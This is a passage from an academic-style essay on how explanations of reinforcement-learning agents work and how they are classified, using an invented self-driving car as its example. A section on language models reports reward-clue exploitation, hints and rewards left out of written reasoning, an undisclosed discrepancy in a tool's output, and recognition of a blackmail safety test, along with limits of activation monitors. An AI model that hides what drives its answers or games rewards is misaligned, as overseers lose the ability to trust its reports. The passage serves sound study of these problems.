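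They also consulted dictionaries and other reference works. Of the six entries they quote for "explanation", five describe information or a set of statements, and only Merriam-Webster's describes an act. This favours Alharin and colleagues, who use the word for the output. Palacio and colleagues use it for the process, so they need another word, "explanans", for what most people already call an explanation. The entries for "interpretation" favour Palacio and colleagues, because all six concern meaning rather than an aim.

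Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, also start from an explanation, but for them interpretation turns an explanation that people find too hard to understand into one they find easier. They argue that neural networks are explainable however complex they are, because anyone with the weights and the input can in principle deduce the output, and a longer deduction is harder to follow but still an explanation.

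The paper's simplest example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. The function |x| explains all its outputs. Someone interested only in positive inputs can use the simpler function f(x) = x, which explains the outputs for those inputs. Similarly, the calculation through a highway agent's 76,000 weights would already explain a lane change. A method that replaced this calculation with a short rule for that stretch of road would be interpreting the explanation.

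*GFGE* (General Framework for Generating Explanations; Zhong, 2026) places interpretation both before and after explanation. An analyst first interprets evidence about the data, the model and its outputs. The analyst then explains by selecting some of the findings and communicating them, and the recipient interprets the explanation. For example, an engineer might study the car's Q-values and send the passenger one sentence about them, which the passenger would still have to interpret.

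Zhong also uses "interpret" in the names of three modules, InterpretData, InterpretModel and InterpretOutput, which extract or organise possible evidence by computation. He has to add that running a module is not an act of interpretation by a person. His framework therefore uses "interpret" in two senses, although it was designed to separate "interpretation" from "explanation".

The evidence for the framework is limited. Zhong applied it to many methods himself, compared it with two rival schemes on three of those methods, and ran no user study. He also notes that systems that act in sequence may need repeated passes through the framework or an extension of it. This matters for reinforcement learning, where an explanation may cover a long sequence of actions, as a HIGHLIGHTS clip does.

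All these authors could agree that somebody examines a policy, produces something, and a reader makes sense of it, but they disagree about which part to call interpretation. Suppose HIGHLIGHTS has produced a clip of the car passing the van and nobody has watched it yet. For Alharin and colleagues, interpretation was the purpose of making the clip. For Palacio and colleagues, the clip has an interpretation if people have agreed how to read it. Under the ISO/IEC draft, it has no interpretation until somebody has understood it.

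The conflict between the first and last of these uses is partly verbal. The aim of making a policy understandable is that a reader will understand it, so Alharin and colleagues name the intended result and ISO/IEC name the achieved one. Similarly, "cure" can mean either a treatment or a recovery. But "we interpreted the policy" can then mislead, because researchers may mean only that they tried to make the policy understandable, while readers take it to mean that somebody now understands it.

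### Separating aim, method, output and understanding

The word "interpretation" alone doesn't specify what should be made understandable or to whom. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2023) observes that authors disagree about what to explain (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder), how (the instrument) and why (the goal), and he argues that different ends call for different means. Making one lane change understandable to a passenger and making the whole policy understandable to a safety engineer would both be "interpretation" for Alharin and colleagues, but Buchholz would count them as different ends because the topic and the stakeholder differ. He uses "explanation" much as they do, for what an instrument produces.

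In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge argues that even specifying a topic and a stakeholder gives only the proximate aim. People usually want to understand a model for some further purpose, which he calls the ultimate aim. He cites a conference where the audience had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk whose workings nobody knew. All but one person chose the human. Explaining the robot might make patients more willing to accept it, but the ultimate aim would be to save lives, which has nothing to do with explanation.

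Boge argues that ultimate aims depend more on the setting than on the individual. In medicine the aim may be to get patients to consent to the most reliable treatment, and in law it may be to establish who is responsible. The invented car could involve both kinds of aim, and a clip that reassures a passenger before a journey might be useless to a court after a crash.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, connect these aims to the reader. In their model, an "explainability approach" provides explanatory information, engaging with that information helps people understand the system better, and this understanding affects whether they get what they wanted. Context influences the last two steps. Langer and colleagues treat understanding as the way explanations achieve every other aim, such as fairness or well-placed trust, and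 they criticise research that lists it as just one benefit among many.

A slightly simpler version of this model is enough to compare methods for reinforcement learning. It has four parts:

- The aim is what somebody wants a particular reader to understand, and for what purpose.
- The method is the procedure.
- The output is what the procedure produces, together with any key that people need to read it.
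- The understanding is what a reader actually takes from the output.

The key belongs with the output because, as Palacio and colleagues point out, people can agree on the key before anyone reads a particular heatmap. The table applies the four parts to the invented car, and its last column shows what a reader would learn if all went well.

| Method | Designers' aim | Procedure | Output | Successful understanding |
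|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Obtain a controller that a computer can verify | Train a tree to imitate the network | Decision tree | The tree steers left when a van is near and the left lane is clear |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Let people judge an agent without watching everything it does | Select states with a large gap between the best and worst Q-values | Video clips | The car passes a slow van on the left when a barrier is on the right |
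| Perturbation saliency | Show which parts of an image affect the agent | Blur patches and measure the change in the network's output | Heatmap | Blurring the barrier moves the output more than blurring the van |
| Reward decomposition | Show the trade-offs behind a choice | Learn a separate Q-value for each type of reward | Bar chart | Compared with going straight, left gives up 1 point of progress for 1.5 points of safety |

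Separating the aim (interpretation) from the output (explanation) helps to locate failures. A passenger who sees the bright barrier in the heatmap may conclude that the car moved left because of it, even though blurring the barrier would not have changed the action. The procedure worked and the heatmap is accurate, so the failure is in the passenger's understanding. A clearer key to the heatmap might prevent it.

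An expert could also read a bar chart correctly and still come away with false numbers if the agent learned its separate Q-values with HRA, which can make them inaccurate. Explaining the chart better wouldn't help, so the engineers would have to change the training. A passenger could watch an accurate HIGHLIGHTS clip attentively and still not learn why the car moved left, because the method doesn't suit that aim.

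### A decision tree that is also the agent

In Conservative Q-Improvement (CQI), another algorithm that Alharin and colleagues review, the method's output is the agent itself. CQI grows a decision tree during learning and adds nodes only when the estimated gain in reward is large enough. Unlike VIPER, it has no network to imitate. On a simple navigation problem, it produced trees with fewer than 100 nodes.

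By the two-word rule, the tree is an explanation because it is the output of an interpretation method, but it is also the policy that moves the robot. Buchholz's account doesn't resolve this, because it concerns explanations of machine learning methods that people consider opaque, and a small tree is not opaque.

Palacio and colleagues discuss a partial precedent, MDNet, a network that examines medical images for signs of bladder cancer and writes a diagnosis with a heatmap for each word. They point out that the explanans is part of the model's output and doesn't come from a separate process. But a network still produces MDNet's words and heatmaps, whereas no other model underlies CQI's tree.

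Zhong classifies operations instead of objects. The same rule has one role if it comes from a surrogate and another if it makes the predictions itself. Zhong adds that even when a model is readable, somebody still has to select the part that answers the reader's question.

In CQI, the tree is therefore the policy when it selects an action, and it serves as an explanation when somebody shows it, or a path through it, to a reader. If the robot runs with nobody looking, the tree is still the policy but not an explanation. Palacio and colleagues similarly say that a description used only by other machines is part of a verification system. On their view, the Pong tree was not an explanation while the verification software examined it.

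A practical way to tell the two roles apart is to change a node and see what else changes. When Bastani and colleagues added a node to the Pong tree, they changed how the paddle moved. If the tree had been a surrogate for a network that was still playing, the same edit would have changed only the explanation, and perhaps made it less accurate.

### One chart and two readers

Suppose an engineer and a passenger look at the same bar chart, which shows that moving left scores 1.5 points better on collisions than going straight. The engineer understands that the agent predicts a smaller total collision penalty after moving left. The passenger thinks that moving left makes a crash 1.5% less likely. The aim, method and output are the same, but the two people understand the output differently.

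*On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) cites earlier work showing that how much people understand from an explanation depends on who they are. Langer and colleagues distinguish users, developers, deployers, regulators and people affected by a decision, and warn that people differ greatly even within a group, for example novice and expert developers.

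Alharin and colleagues would count one explanation and have no term for the difference between the two readers. The ISO/IEC draft and Zhong would allow two interpretations. For Palacio and colleagues, there is one interpretation, the agreed meaning of the bars, and the passenger has misunderstood it. Erasmus and colleagues would say the chart is an explanation regardless of who understands it, and the passenger needs another explanation that is easier to understand.

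Each answer is partly right, but the position of Palacio and colleagues has an important advantage, because an agreed key provides a standard for calling a reading mistaken. If an interpretation is whatever a reader makes of the chart, the passenger's belief about a 1.5% lower risk is as much an interpretation as the engineer's. Even with a key, readers can learn different things from the same chart because they bring different knowledge and questions to it. The passenger might read the bars correctly and conclude that the car is cautious, while the engineer also reads them correctly and concludes that the collision penalty is too small.

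### What the two words leave out

Alharin and colleagues' proposal has terms for the aim and the output but no separate one for the method, although "interpretation method" works well enough. More importantly, it leaves out the reader. It doesn't distinguish an explanation that somebody has understood from one that nobody has read, and "interpretation" doesn't specify who should understand what, or for what purpose.

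The proposal also sets no minimum standard for an explanation, so any output qualifies, including a tree of 9,757 nodes. Palacio and colleagues require an explanation to help a person understand. Erasmus and colleagues reject that requirement but ask for an accurate account. The looser usage lets people call something a bad explanation without contradicting themselves, but it also means that calling a heatmap an explanation is no evidence that it is accurate or has helped anyone.

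Researchers often leave that evidence out. Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications claiming that explainable AI can satisfy people's needs, such as safety, fairness or usability. Most asserted the benefit without testing it.

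## Justification as reasons for an action, not its causes

A passenger who asks why the hypothetical car moved left may want to know whether moving left was a good idea. Miller calls an answer to that question a "justification", following Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). A justification explains why a decision is good, but is not necessarily meant to explain how the system made it.

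A causal account is wrong if the factors it cites made no difference to the action, whereas a justification is wrong if its reasons are false or don't support the action. Miller's definition doesn't specify who decides what counts as good. The reward is an obvious standard for a reinforcement learning agent, but the passenger and the traffic police may have different standards.

### Reasons and causes in the driving example

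Miller recommends a formal definition of causes by Halpern and Pearl to AI researchers. Informally, a set of facts is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the event both occurred.
2. The event would not have occurred if the facts had been different in some way.
3. The set contains nothing irrelevant.

In the driving state, the van passes this test and the barrier fails it, because blurring the van makes the car go straight, while blurring the barrier leaves it moving left. (Blurring an object isn't the same as removing it from the road, but in the invented example it can stand for that.)

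The statement "The car moved left because there was a barrier on the right" sounds sensible, but it is false as a causal account and a weaker justification than it seems. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. This is a good answer to why she didn't leave the door closed, but a poor one to why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot explains both actions. Similarly, the barrier is a good reason not to steer right, but it supports going straight as much as moving left.

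A justification for an action can be sound and still have nothing to do with what caused the action. Suppose there was a deep pothole in the car's old lane, and the car has no sensor that detects potholes. Avoiding the pothole was a good reason to move left, but the pothole could not have influenced the network's choice, so the car may drive into the next one.

The true cause of an action may also fail to justify it. The "Fast and Furious" agent that Septon and colleagues trained earned 5 points for changing lanes. If the invented car had learned from the same reward, it might have moved left only because lane changes had earned points. An engineer would want to know that cause, but a passenger would not accept it as a reason for the manoeuvre.

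One fact can also be both a cause of an action and a reason for it. In the original example, moving left beats going straight only because of its advantage on collisions, so that advantage helped to produce the choice, and it is also a reason most passengers would accept. Biran and Cotton's distinction doesn't rule this out. A justification may describe the cause, but we can't assume that it does.

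### Programs that could list their rules but not defend them

Designers of expert systems, programs that gave advice by following rules taken from specialists, faced this problem decades ago. They usually explained such a program by translating its code, or a record of the steps it had carried out, into English. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, accepted that this could adequately show what a program did, but it could not show why those actions were reasonable.

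His main example was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of a heart drug. If a patient had a high level of calcium in the blood, the program reduced the dose. A translation of the code could show a doctor this rule, but not the medical reason for it. High calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to produce spontaneous beats, which can lead to a dangerously abnormal rhythm.

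Swartout argued in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that this knowledge never appears in the code because programmers need it only while they are writing the program. They could add sentences written in advance, which he called canned text, but nothing in the program would keep those sentences true after somebody changed a rule.

Swartout's (1983) solution was to have a computer write the advisor. His system, XPLAIN, started from a general goal, medical facts and principles for using those facts. It broke the goal into increasingly specific steps until it had a working program, and recorded how it had done so. To justify a rule, XPLAIN traced it through this record to the facts and principles it had used to write that part of the program.

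Reinforcement learning leaves no comparable record. Training adjusts thousands or billions of weights to increase the reward, and nobody writes down a reason for moving left behind a slow van. The designers do have reasons for choosing the reward. Reward decomposition keeps some of them in the way it splits the reward, but the resulting bar chart can justify an action only by the standard of that reward. If the designers made the penalty for collisions too small, the chart can make a dangerous move look justified.

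Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, write that rule-based expert systems often didn't need a separate justification, because the user could follow the rules that led to a conclusion and judge whether it was valid. Their view fits users such as a cardiologist, who can supply the medical reason for the calcium rule from memory, while Swartout's fits trainees who don't yet know that reason.

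Biran and McKeown argue that even the cardiologist loses this advantage with machine learning. Most models are too complex and too quantitative for people without training in the subject, however openly somebody presents the calculation. Their own method produces a short text about the evidence behind a prediction instead of a description of the model. It works on linear models, which multiply each feature by a learned coefficient and add up the results. For each feature, it compares two numbers:

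effect = coefficient × the feature's value in this case

importance = coefficient × the feature's average value in training examples of the predicted class

Suppose a linear model predicts whether it is safe to overtake, and the gap in the left lane has a coefficient of 0.2 per metre. If the average gap in safe cases is 40 metres, the feature's importance is 8. If the gap is only 5 metres in the present case, its effect is 1. Biran and McKeown call this "missing evidence", because a feature that usually supports the prediction hardly does so here. Other features may be "exceptional evidence", which matters more than usual, or "counter-evidence", which the rest of the evidence outweighs. The justification leaves out features whose importance and effect are both low.

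A user who learns that the gap contributed almost nothing has good reason to doubt the prediction. In an experiment, these texts significantly improved people's ability to judge whether predictions were correct, and people were more satisfied with them. This is a demanding use of justification because the text includes reasons to doubt the system as well as reasons to agree with it, and takes both from the model's own calculation. To use this method on a neural network, someone would first have to approximate the network with a linear model near the case in question, and any errors in the approximation would carry over into the text.

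### Explanations that are supposed to justify

Surveys of reinforcement learning often ignore the distinction between justifying an action and explaining what caused it. Alharin and colleagues, for example, write that explanations "justify" an action. This is harmless in everyday English, since people who ask for a justification often just want to know the reasons for a decision, but it is too strong as a technical description. A heatmap that highlights a barrier gives no reason to approve of moving left, and a path through a VIPER tree shows the rule but not whether the rule is good.

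Researchers often don't separate explanation from justification. Miller lists "justifying autonomous agent behaviour" among the applications of explanation, several pages before he distinguishes the two words. Biran and McKeown note that earlier researchers working on justification more often called their results explanations and assumed that these served as justifications.

The classification of methods can also blur the distinction. Milani and colleagues have a category for feature importance, which they define as identifying the features that affect an agent's choice of action. They include rationale generation in this category, although it produces reasons that a person might give for the action, and those reasons may cite features that had no effect on the agent. Milani and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they discuss the method, but their table of categories does not show it.

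### Rationales learned from people

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues introduced this approach in *Rationalization* (2018). They wanted an agent to account for its behaviour as if a person had behaved that way. They recorded people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. They then trained a neural network of the kind used in machine translation to turn a game state and an action into a sentence. When a separately trained agent played the game, the network supplied a reason for each move.

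In a later version, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues paused the game after each move so that players could say why they had made it. They trained two kinds of generator. One focused on the area around the frog and produced short reasons, and the other used the whole board and produced more detailed ones.

The players were explaining their own moves, and the network's input was the game state and the action, without the agent's Q-values. If two agents made the same move in the same state for different reasons, the network's explanations would not reflect the difference.

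In the 2018 study, people found the rationales more satisfying than either an agent that only announced its moves or one that displayed numerical values. In the 2019 study, people rated the generated rationales above randomly selected ones for confidence, human-likeness, adequate justification and understandability. They generally preferred the detailed rationales when they wanted to form a stable picture of how the agent behaved.

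These are good results for justification, and one of the ratings used that word. They can't show that the rationales accurately described what caused the agent's actions, because the participants had no access to those causes. A more satisfying explanation may also be less causally accurate. People found the numerical display less satisfying than sentences learned from human players, although numbers of that kind are much closer to what determines an agent's move.

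Ehsan and colleagues argued that non-experts can understand rationales easily, that an agent can produce them quickly enough to use during a task, and that human-like communication may improve rapport and make people more willing to work with the agent. They didn't claim that rationales reveal how an agent decides, but rationales may still be enough for someone playing alongside a game character.

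Miller's discussion of why people explain things shows that this defence becomes risky when the person giving an explanation has a different goal from the person receiving it. If a designer wants people to trust an agent, a convincing account could serve that purpose better than the true cause. Miller allows that such an account might sometimes be preferable, for example if it leads somebody to act beneficially. But the recipient asked in order to understand the decision, and may never discover that the designer had a different goal.

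Milani and colleagues object more strongly, warning that plausible but invalid rationales may increase people's trust in an agent, and that this trust is unfounded unless the rationales are grounded in the agent's decision-making. Their point applies especially to mistakes. A generator that has learned from sensible players may give a sensible reason for a move that the agent made because of a fault. For the invented car, it might produce "I moved left to keep away from the barrier" every time the car moves left, even when it hits a cyclist.

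Rationales still have some uses despite this warning. A designer could present one as a reason in favour of a move, without suggesting that it was the agent's reason, and let people check it against the game. But an engineer looking for a fault needs the move's actual cause, and so does anyone who wants to predict what the agent will do next.

### The written reasoning of language models

In Frogger, one system chose the moves and another gave the reasons, but a language model can do both. It is also a policy in the sense used for other agents, with the text so far as its state and the next piece of text as its action. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

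This reasoning may be a record of how the model arrived at its answer, or an argument for an answer it reached in some other way. The first reading has some support, because the model takes the earlier text as input when it produces the later text. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, unlike a Frogger rationale, which cannot affect the move. A good argument would justify the answer under either reading.

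Chen, Benton and colleagues tested the first reading in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. They then looked at cases where a model gave the hinted answer only with the hint. The hint probably helped cause the answer in these cases, by Halpern and Pearl's second condition. Yet it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

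They also used reinforcement learning to train a model in six environments where it could earn reward for wrong answers by exploiting a clue. It learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions. In five of the six environments, it mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time. The training changed what caused the model's answers without a matching change in the reasons it gave for them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a similar omission in a newer model. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without further instructions, it always gave an odd number. When the instructions also contained a formula that awarded 0.2 points for an even number, it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the points. They note that this behaviour was brittle,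 so it doesn't show how often the model would react to a reward in ordinary use.

Another of their tests shows how the justification for an answer can differ from its cause. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem, whose correct answer was 491, with a code-execution tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. Anyone can justify that answer by doing the arithmetic, but a user would naturally and wrongly assume that it came from the tool.

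Omissions like these matter more if models can do more without writing anything down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. He also cites a finding by OpenAI that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader is less likely to catch a problem. Written reasoning is still useful to a monitor when a model writes down an intention to cheat, but these findings weaken any inference that a model has no such intention because it hasn't written one down.

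### Text decoded from internal activity

Researchers can also look for causes inside the model. Between receiving words and producing words, a language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes under their usual name, activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a way to translate them into text. They start with two copies of the language model and train them as a pair:

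1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the second copy learns to make better use of them.

The reward is −‖h − h′‖², where h is the original activation and h′ is its reconstruction, so a smaller error gives a higher reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure quality as the fraction of the variation in activations that the reconstructions capture. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the reconstructions still missed a substantial part of the information.

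In rationale generation, the Frogger network learned to produce what a person would say, which it could do without any information about the agent. Here, a description gets a high reward only if it carries information about the activation, but the text doesn't have to be true or even readable. To make it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started by training the first copy on summaries of ordinary text, and later penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing.

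In the odd-number test, the decoded text referred to the reward for even numbers, which the model's answer did not mention. To check whether this had influenced the choice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the decoded text so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at a single point in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

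This is good evidence of a cause, because changing the factor changed the action. It is also a real case like the lane-change bonus. "Even numbers earn points" helps account for the answer 42, but it doesn't justify that answer to a user who asked for an odd number.

Such interventions don't always succeed. When the model was completing a rhyme, the decoded text suggested that it had chosen "rabbit" before it began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, but the rhyme changed as intended only about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, which suggests that the edit had captured only part of the plan.

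For the rigged calculator, the decoded text indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an output, supported this. The decoded text also referred to deception, but only where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

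The descriptions also contain many invented details. One description of an input about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the input never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to establish whether any particular claim was true.

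Researchers can check these inventions only by comparing them with the input, and they can't check claims about what the model inferred that way. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, while the decoded text described the situation as a "constructed scenario". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims indirectly. They found that references to being tested were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when they made the tests more realistic. This supports the method in general, but it can't establish why Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer.

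Other techniques for reading activations have similar problems. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a technique that lists the concepts a model represents at each stage of processing. Much of the improvement came from discarding groups of activations that gave poor results, and they still had to filter out spurious words. Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on methods that turn activations into text, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

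## Classifying methods by timing, scope, format and fidelity

Surveys sort the several hundred methods for understanding agents partly to help engineers choose among them. Most surveys take their criteria from research on machine learning in general, where the typical model makes a single prediction, such as whether a photo shows a cat. Alharin and colleagues, for example, drew on Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. In an older edition, under the heading *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, Molnar sorts methods by whether they are intrinsic or post-hoc, the kind of result they give, whether they work on any model or only some, and whether they explain one prediction or the whole model.

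### Why surveys borrow their criteria

One advantage of borrowing labels is that they are already familiar. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained or proposed classifications. The classifications differed a great deal, and the only distinctions they broadly shared were intrinsic or post-hoc, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global. Someone who knows these labels from work on image classifiers can use them for agents straight away.

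The definitions also apply easily to reinforcement learning, because a policy maps a state to an action much as a classifier maps an image to a label. LIME, a widely used method, explains one prediction by fitting a linear function to the model's outputs for similar inputs and reading off the weight of each feature. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* notes that Gjaerum and colleagues used LIME on an agent that docks a ship. LIME is post-hoc and local in that case, as it is when it explains a classifier's prediction.

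Shared labels also help researchers compare fields. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) applies them to models that examine tissue samples, and a heatmap over a tissue sample is much the same kind of explanation as a heatmap over a frame of Pong. Researchers can then also borrow tests from other fields. For example, Alharin and colleagues suggest that people who use saliency maps on agents could add two checks that Adebayo and colleagues did not design for sequences of decisions.

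However, none of the borrowed criteria concerns the reward or the passage of time. Alharin and colleagues point out that saliency maps do not easily capture how an agent's inputs change from moment to moment, and the labels "local" and "post-hoc" do not reflect this limitation.

### The six criteria

Alharin and colleagues first classify methods by "explanation type", of which there are three. Post-hoc methods leave the original model unchanged. They include HIGHLIGHTS and all other summaries, explanations in natural language, and most methods that produce images. Intrinsic methods replace the model with a readable one, such as a decision tree, a formula or a program in a small language made for the task. The third type combines the two by altering the model without replacing it. It consists of saliency maps from an attention layer, an added part of the network that weights each region of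 the image. Sorokin and colleagues added such a layer to an Atari-playing network, which then did about as well as similar networks without one.

It is not always clear whether a method alters a network or replaces it. Alharin and colleagues classify one method as intrinsic, but it adds layers to an ordinary Atari network that learn to reconstruct the screen, so by their own definition it should count as combined. It can also be unclear whether a method is intrinsic or post-hoc. *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2021) gives the example of a probe, a small model that reads information out of a network's internal activity. If researchers train the probe alongside the network, but only in the last round of training, neither label clearly fits.

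Scope is how much of the agent's behaviour an explanation covers. Alharin and colleagues call a method local if it explains why the agent chose a specific action or group of actions, and global if it explains the agent's general behaviour or strategy. Their local methods are saliency maps, answers to users' questions, and counterfactual states, which are slightly altered images that would have led the agent to act differently. Their global methods include HIGHLIGHTS, every intrinsic method, and abstracted policy graphs, which merge similar states into groups and show how likely the agent is to move from one group to another.

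The phrase "group of actions" makes this boundary vague. A single HIGHLIGHTS clip of the invented car passing a van shows a group of actions, yet the whole set of clips is meant to convey a strategy. Answers to questions are also hard to classify. They count as local because each one responds to a specific query, but a user of Hayes and Shah's system can ask, "When do you turn left?" The system finds the states in which turning left is likely and describes them, so the answer covers the agent's left turns in general.

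"Format" is what the reader sees, and the survey has four kinds: text, images, lists of states or state-action pairs, and rules. Decision trees and programs count as rules. HIGHLIGHTS counts as a list, although the viewer watches a video. A bar chart of Q-values could count as an image, but a reader needs the numbers more than the picture. Speith proposes a longer list of formats that includes numbers, arguments, models and mixtures. He also says the format is worth recording because text takes time to read and may not suit people who have to decide quickly. For example, a passenger may have only two seconds to take the wheel.

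"Order" is when someone applies the method. According to Alharin and colleagues, analysis before training gives information about the environment, analysis during training can show whether the agent is learning, memorising or just changing its weights at random, and analysis after training shows what the agent has learned. They place saliency maps, natural-language explanations, HIGHLIGHTS and several other summaries after training. "Interestingness" analysis spans all three periods because it collects some statistics before training, such as which rewards are unusually high or low, and others during and after training.

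For many methods, though, the order depends on how the method is used. In *STACHE*, Elashkin and Grumberg (2025) applied a single method to an agent at three stages of training. Their method starts from one state, changes its variables a step at a time and checks what the policy would do. The explanation has two parts: the connected set of similar states in which the agent would take the same action, and the smallest changes that would make it act differently.

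Elashkin and Grumberg's agent drove a taxi in a simple grid world. In one state, the taxi was on the same square as its passenger. The untrained agent drove north into a wall, as it would have done in a set of nine states with little in common. Halfway through training and at the end, the agent picked the passenger up, and the set had shrunk to three states that differed only in the destination. In another state, the taxi needed to go south. The half-trained agent went north, and any one-step change to the state altered its choice. The fully trained agent went south, as it would have done in a connected set of 125 states. Elashkin and Grumberg used the same procedure each time, and each saved copy of the agent was a complete policy that they could have explained without the others.

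Alharin and colleagues consider order only for post-hoc methods, because an intrinsic model replaces the original, so timing seems irrelevant. This isn't convincing, because some intrinsic models change during training. A CQI tree grows as the agent learns, and an engineer could inspect it halfway through training and find out as much about the learning as from a heatmap.

The survey's fifth criterion is whether a method is model-agnostic or model-specific, but the section on it defines neither term. Instead, it calls replacing a complex model with a readable one intrinsic, and using another method alongside the complex model post-hoc. This repeats the first criterion without the combined type, so the survey now classifies saliency maps from attention layers as intrinsic, though it classified them as combined one page earlier.

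*Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* gives the usual definitions. A model-specific method works only for certain classes of model, while a model-agnostic one works for any, typically by comparing inputs with outputs and without access to the weights. Alharin and colleagues use the term in this sense when they later describe perturbation-based saliency maps as more model-agnostic than gradient-based ones, which require a differentiable model. In the *Methods Overview* chapter of the textbook's current edition, Molnar gives flexibility as the main strength of model-agnostic methods, because a team can replace its model and keep the same kind of explanation, or keep the model and try another kind.

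In reinforcement learning, a method described as "model-agnostic" may still work only with certain agents. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* uses the term for its own method, but that method needs a network of Q-values from the original agent. HIGHLIGHTS also needs Q-values. Elashkin and Grumberg's method only needs to query the policy, but the policy must always choose the same action in the same state, and the states must consist of separate variables with discrete values. An engineer would learn more from a list of each method's requirements than from the label "model-agnostic" or "model-specific".

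The last criterion is "fidelity and accuracy", where accuracy means how well a model does its task. Alharin and colleagues consider fidelity more important for post-hoc methods, since the original model stays in use. Accuracy matters more for intrinsic methods, because a tree that replaces the original network doesn't need to agree with it. They don't sort methods into classes by this criterion, but report results where they have them. For example, Vasic and colleagues replaced VIPER's single tree with several specialised trees and reported both higher fidelity and higher rewards.

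### Puiutta and Veith's grid

Puiutta and Veith use only two of these criteria, scope and timing, and cross them to make four cells. They define timing as when somebody extracts the explanation. An intrinsic model is readable from training onwards, while a post-hoc method analyses a model after training. The table lists some methods in each cell.

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Policies written as programs; policies made of fuzzy rules | Hierarchical policies |
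| Post-hoc | Reward decomposition; policy distillation; linear model U-trees | Structural causal models; interestingness elements; linear model U-trees |

Their main example of an intrinsic and global method is one by Verma and colleagues. It first trains a neural network on the task, then searches for a program in a readable language that behaves as much like the network as possible. In a car-racing simulator, the program drove more slowly than the network, but it steered more smoothly and coped better with blocked sensors and unfamiliar tracks.

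The intrinsic and local cell contains only one agent, by Shu and colleagues, which stacks blocks in Minecraft. It can use its skills only through short human descriptions, such as "find blue", "get blue" and "put blue", so an observer can tell which step each movement belongs to.

A post-hoc, local method by Madumal and colleagues answers questions about an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. When asked why the agent did not build a barracks, the system replies that a supply depot was more desirable because more depots would help the agent destroy more enemy units and buildings.

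Linear model U-trees appear in two cells because they have been used to explain both a whole policy and a single frame. They are decision trees with a linear formula at each leaf, and they approximate a network's Q-values. Liu and colleagues used one to rank features by their influence across a whole policy. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, velocity had an influence of about 377 and position about 171. They also used this kind of tree to mark the important patches of a single frame in the game Flappy Bird.

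The grid is easy to remember and shows where methods are scarce. Of its 15 methods, 12 are post-hoc and only three are intrinsic, while global and local methods are roughly balanced. Puiutta and Veith describe their list as non-exhaustive, so these numbers are weak evidence about the whole field.

Timing does not fully explain this classification. Verma and colleagues' program and Liu and colleagues' tree both imitate a network that has already learned the task, yet the program is in the intrinsic row and the tree is in the post-hoc row. Their uses explain the difference better, since the program takes over the driving from the network, whereas the tree is used to explain the network.

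### How many combinations are possible

Criteria are most informative when they are independent, meaning that a method's category under one doesn't limit its category under the others. Of the six criteria that Alharin and colleagues use, only fidelity has no categories. The other five divide methods into three types, two scopes, four formats, three orders, and agnostic or specific. If these five were independent, they would allow 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations.

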